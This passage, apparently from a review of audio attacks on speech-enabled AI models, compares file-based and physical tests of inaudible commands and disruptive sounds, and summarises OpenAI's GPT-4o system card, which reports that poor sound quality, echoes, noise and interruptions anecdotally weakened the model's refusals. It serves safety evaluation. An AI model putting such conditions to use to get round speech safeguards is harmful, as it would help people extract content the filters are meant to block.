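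Most tests also send the recording to the model as a file. A sound played in a room picks up echo and noise, and the loudspeaker and microphone alter it too. Physical conditions affect some attacks more than others. In the physical tests by Liu and colleagues, inaudible commands worked much less often when their source did not face the microphone, while the siren that Yun and colleagues played aloud still disrupted speech recognition. Tests that use files are therefore good evidence about attacks through an uploaded recording or podcast, but weaker evidence about attacks on a smart speaker.

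### What developers disclose

Developers can test the safety of their own closed models, including the filters around them, and some publish the results in a document called a system card. OpenAI's August 2024 card for GPT-4o is an early example that covers speech. OpenAI converted written safety tests into synthetic speech and found that the model mostly refused the same requests when they were spoken. It acknowledged that synthetic speech might not represent real users, with their varied intonation, background noise and overlapping voices.

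The card also described anecdotal evidence that poor sound quality, background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safety behaviour. This warning was useful, but it included no rate that other researchers could compare with their own. OpenAI has since released several generations of models, so the evidence reveals little about how its current ones respond to such conditions.
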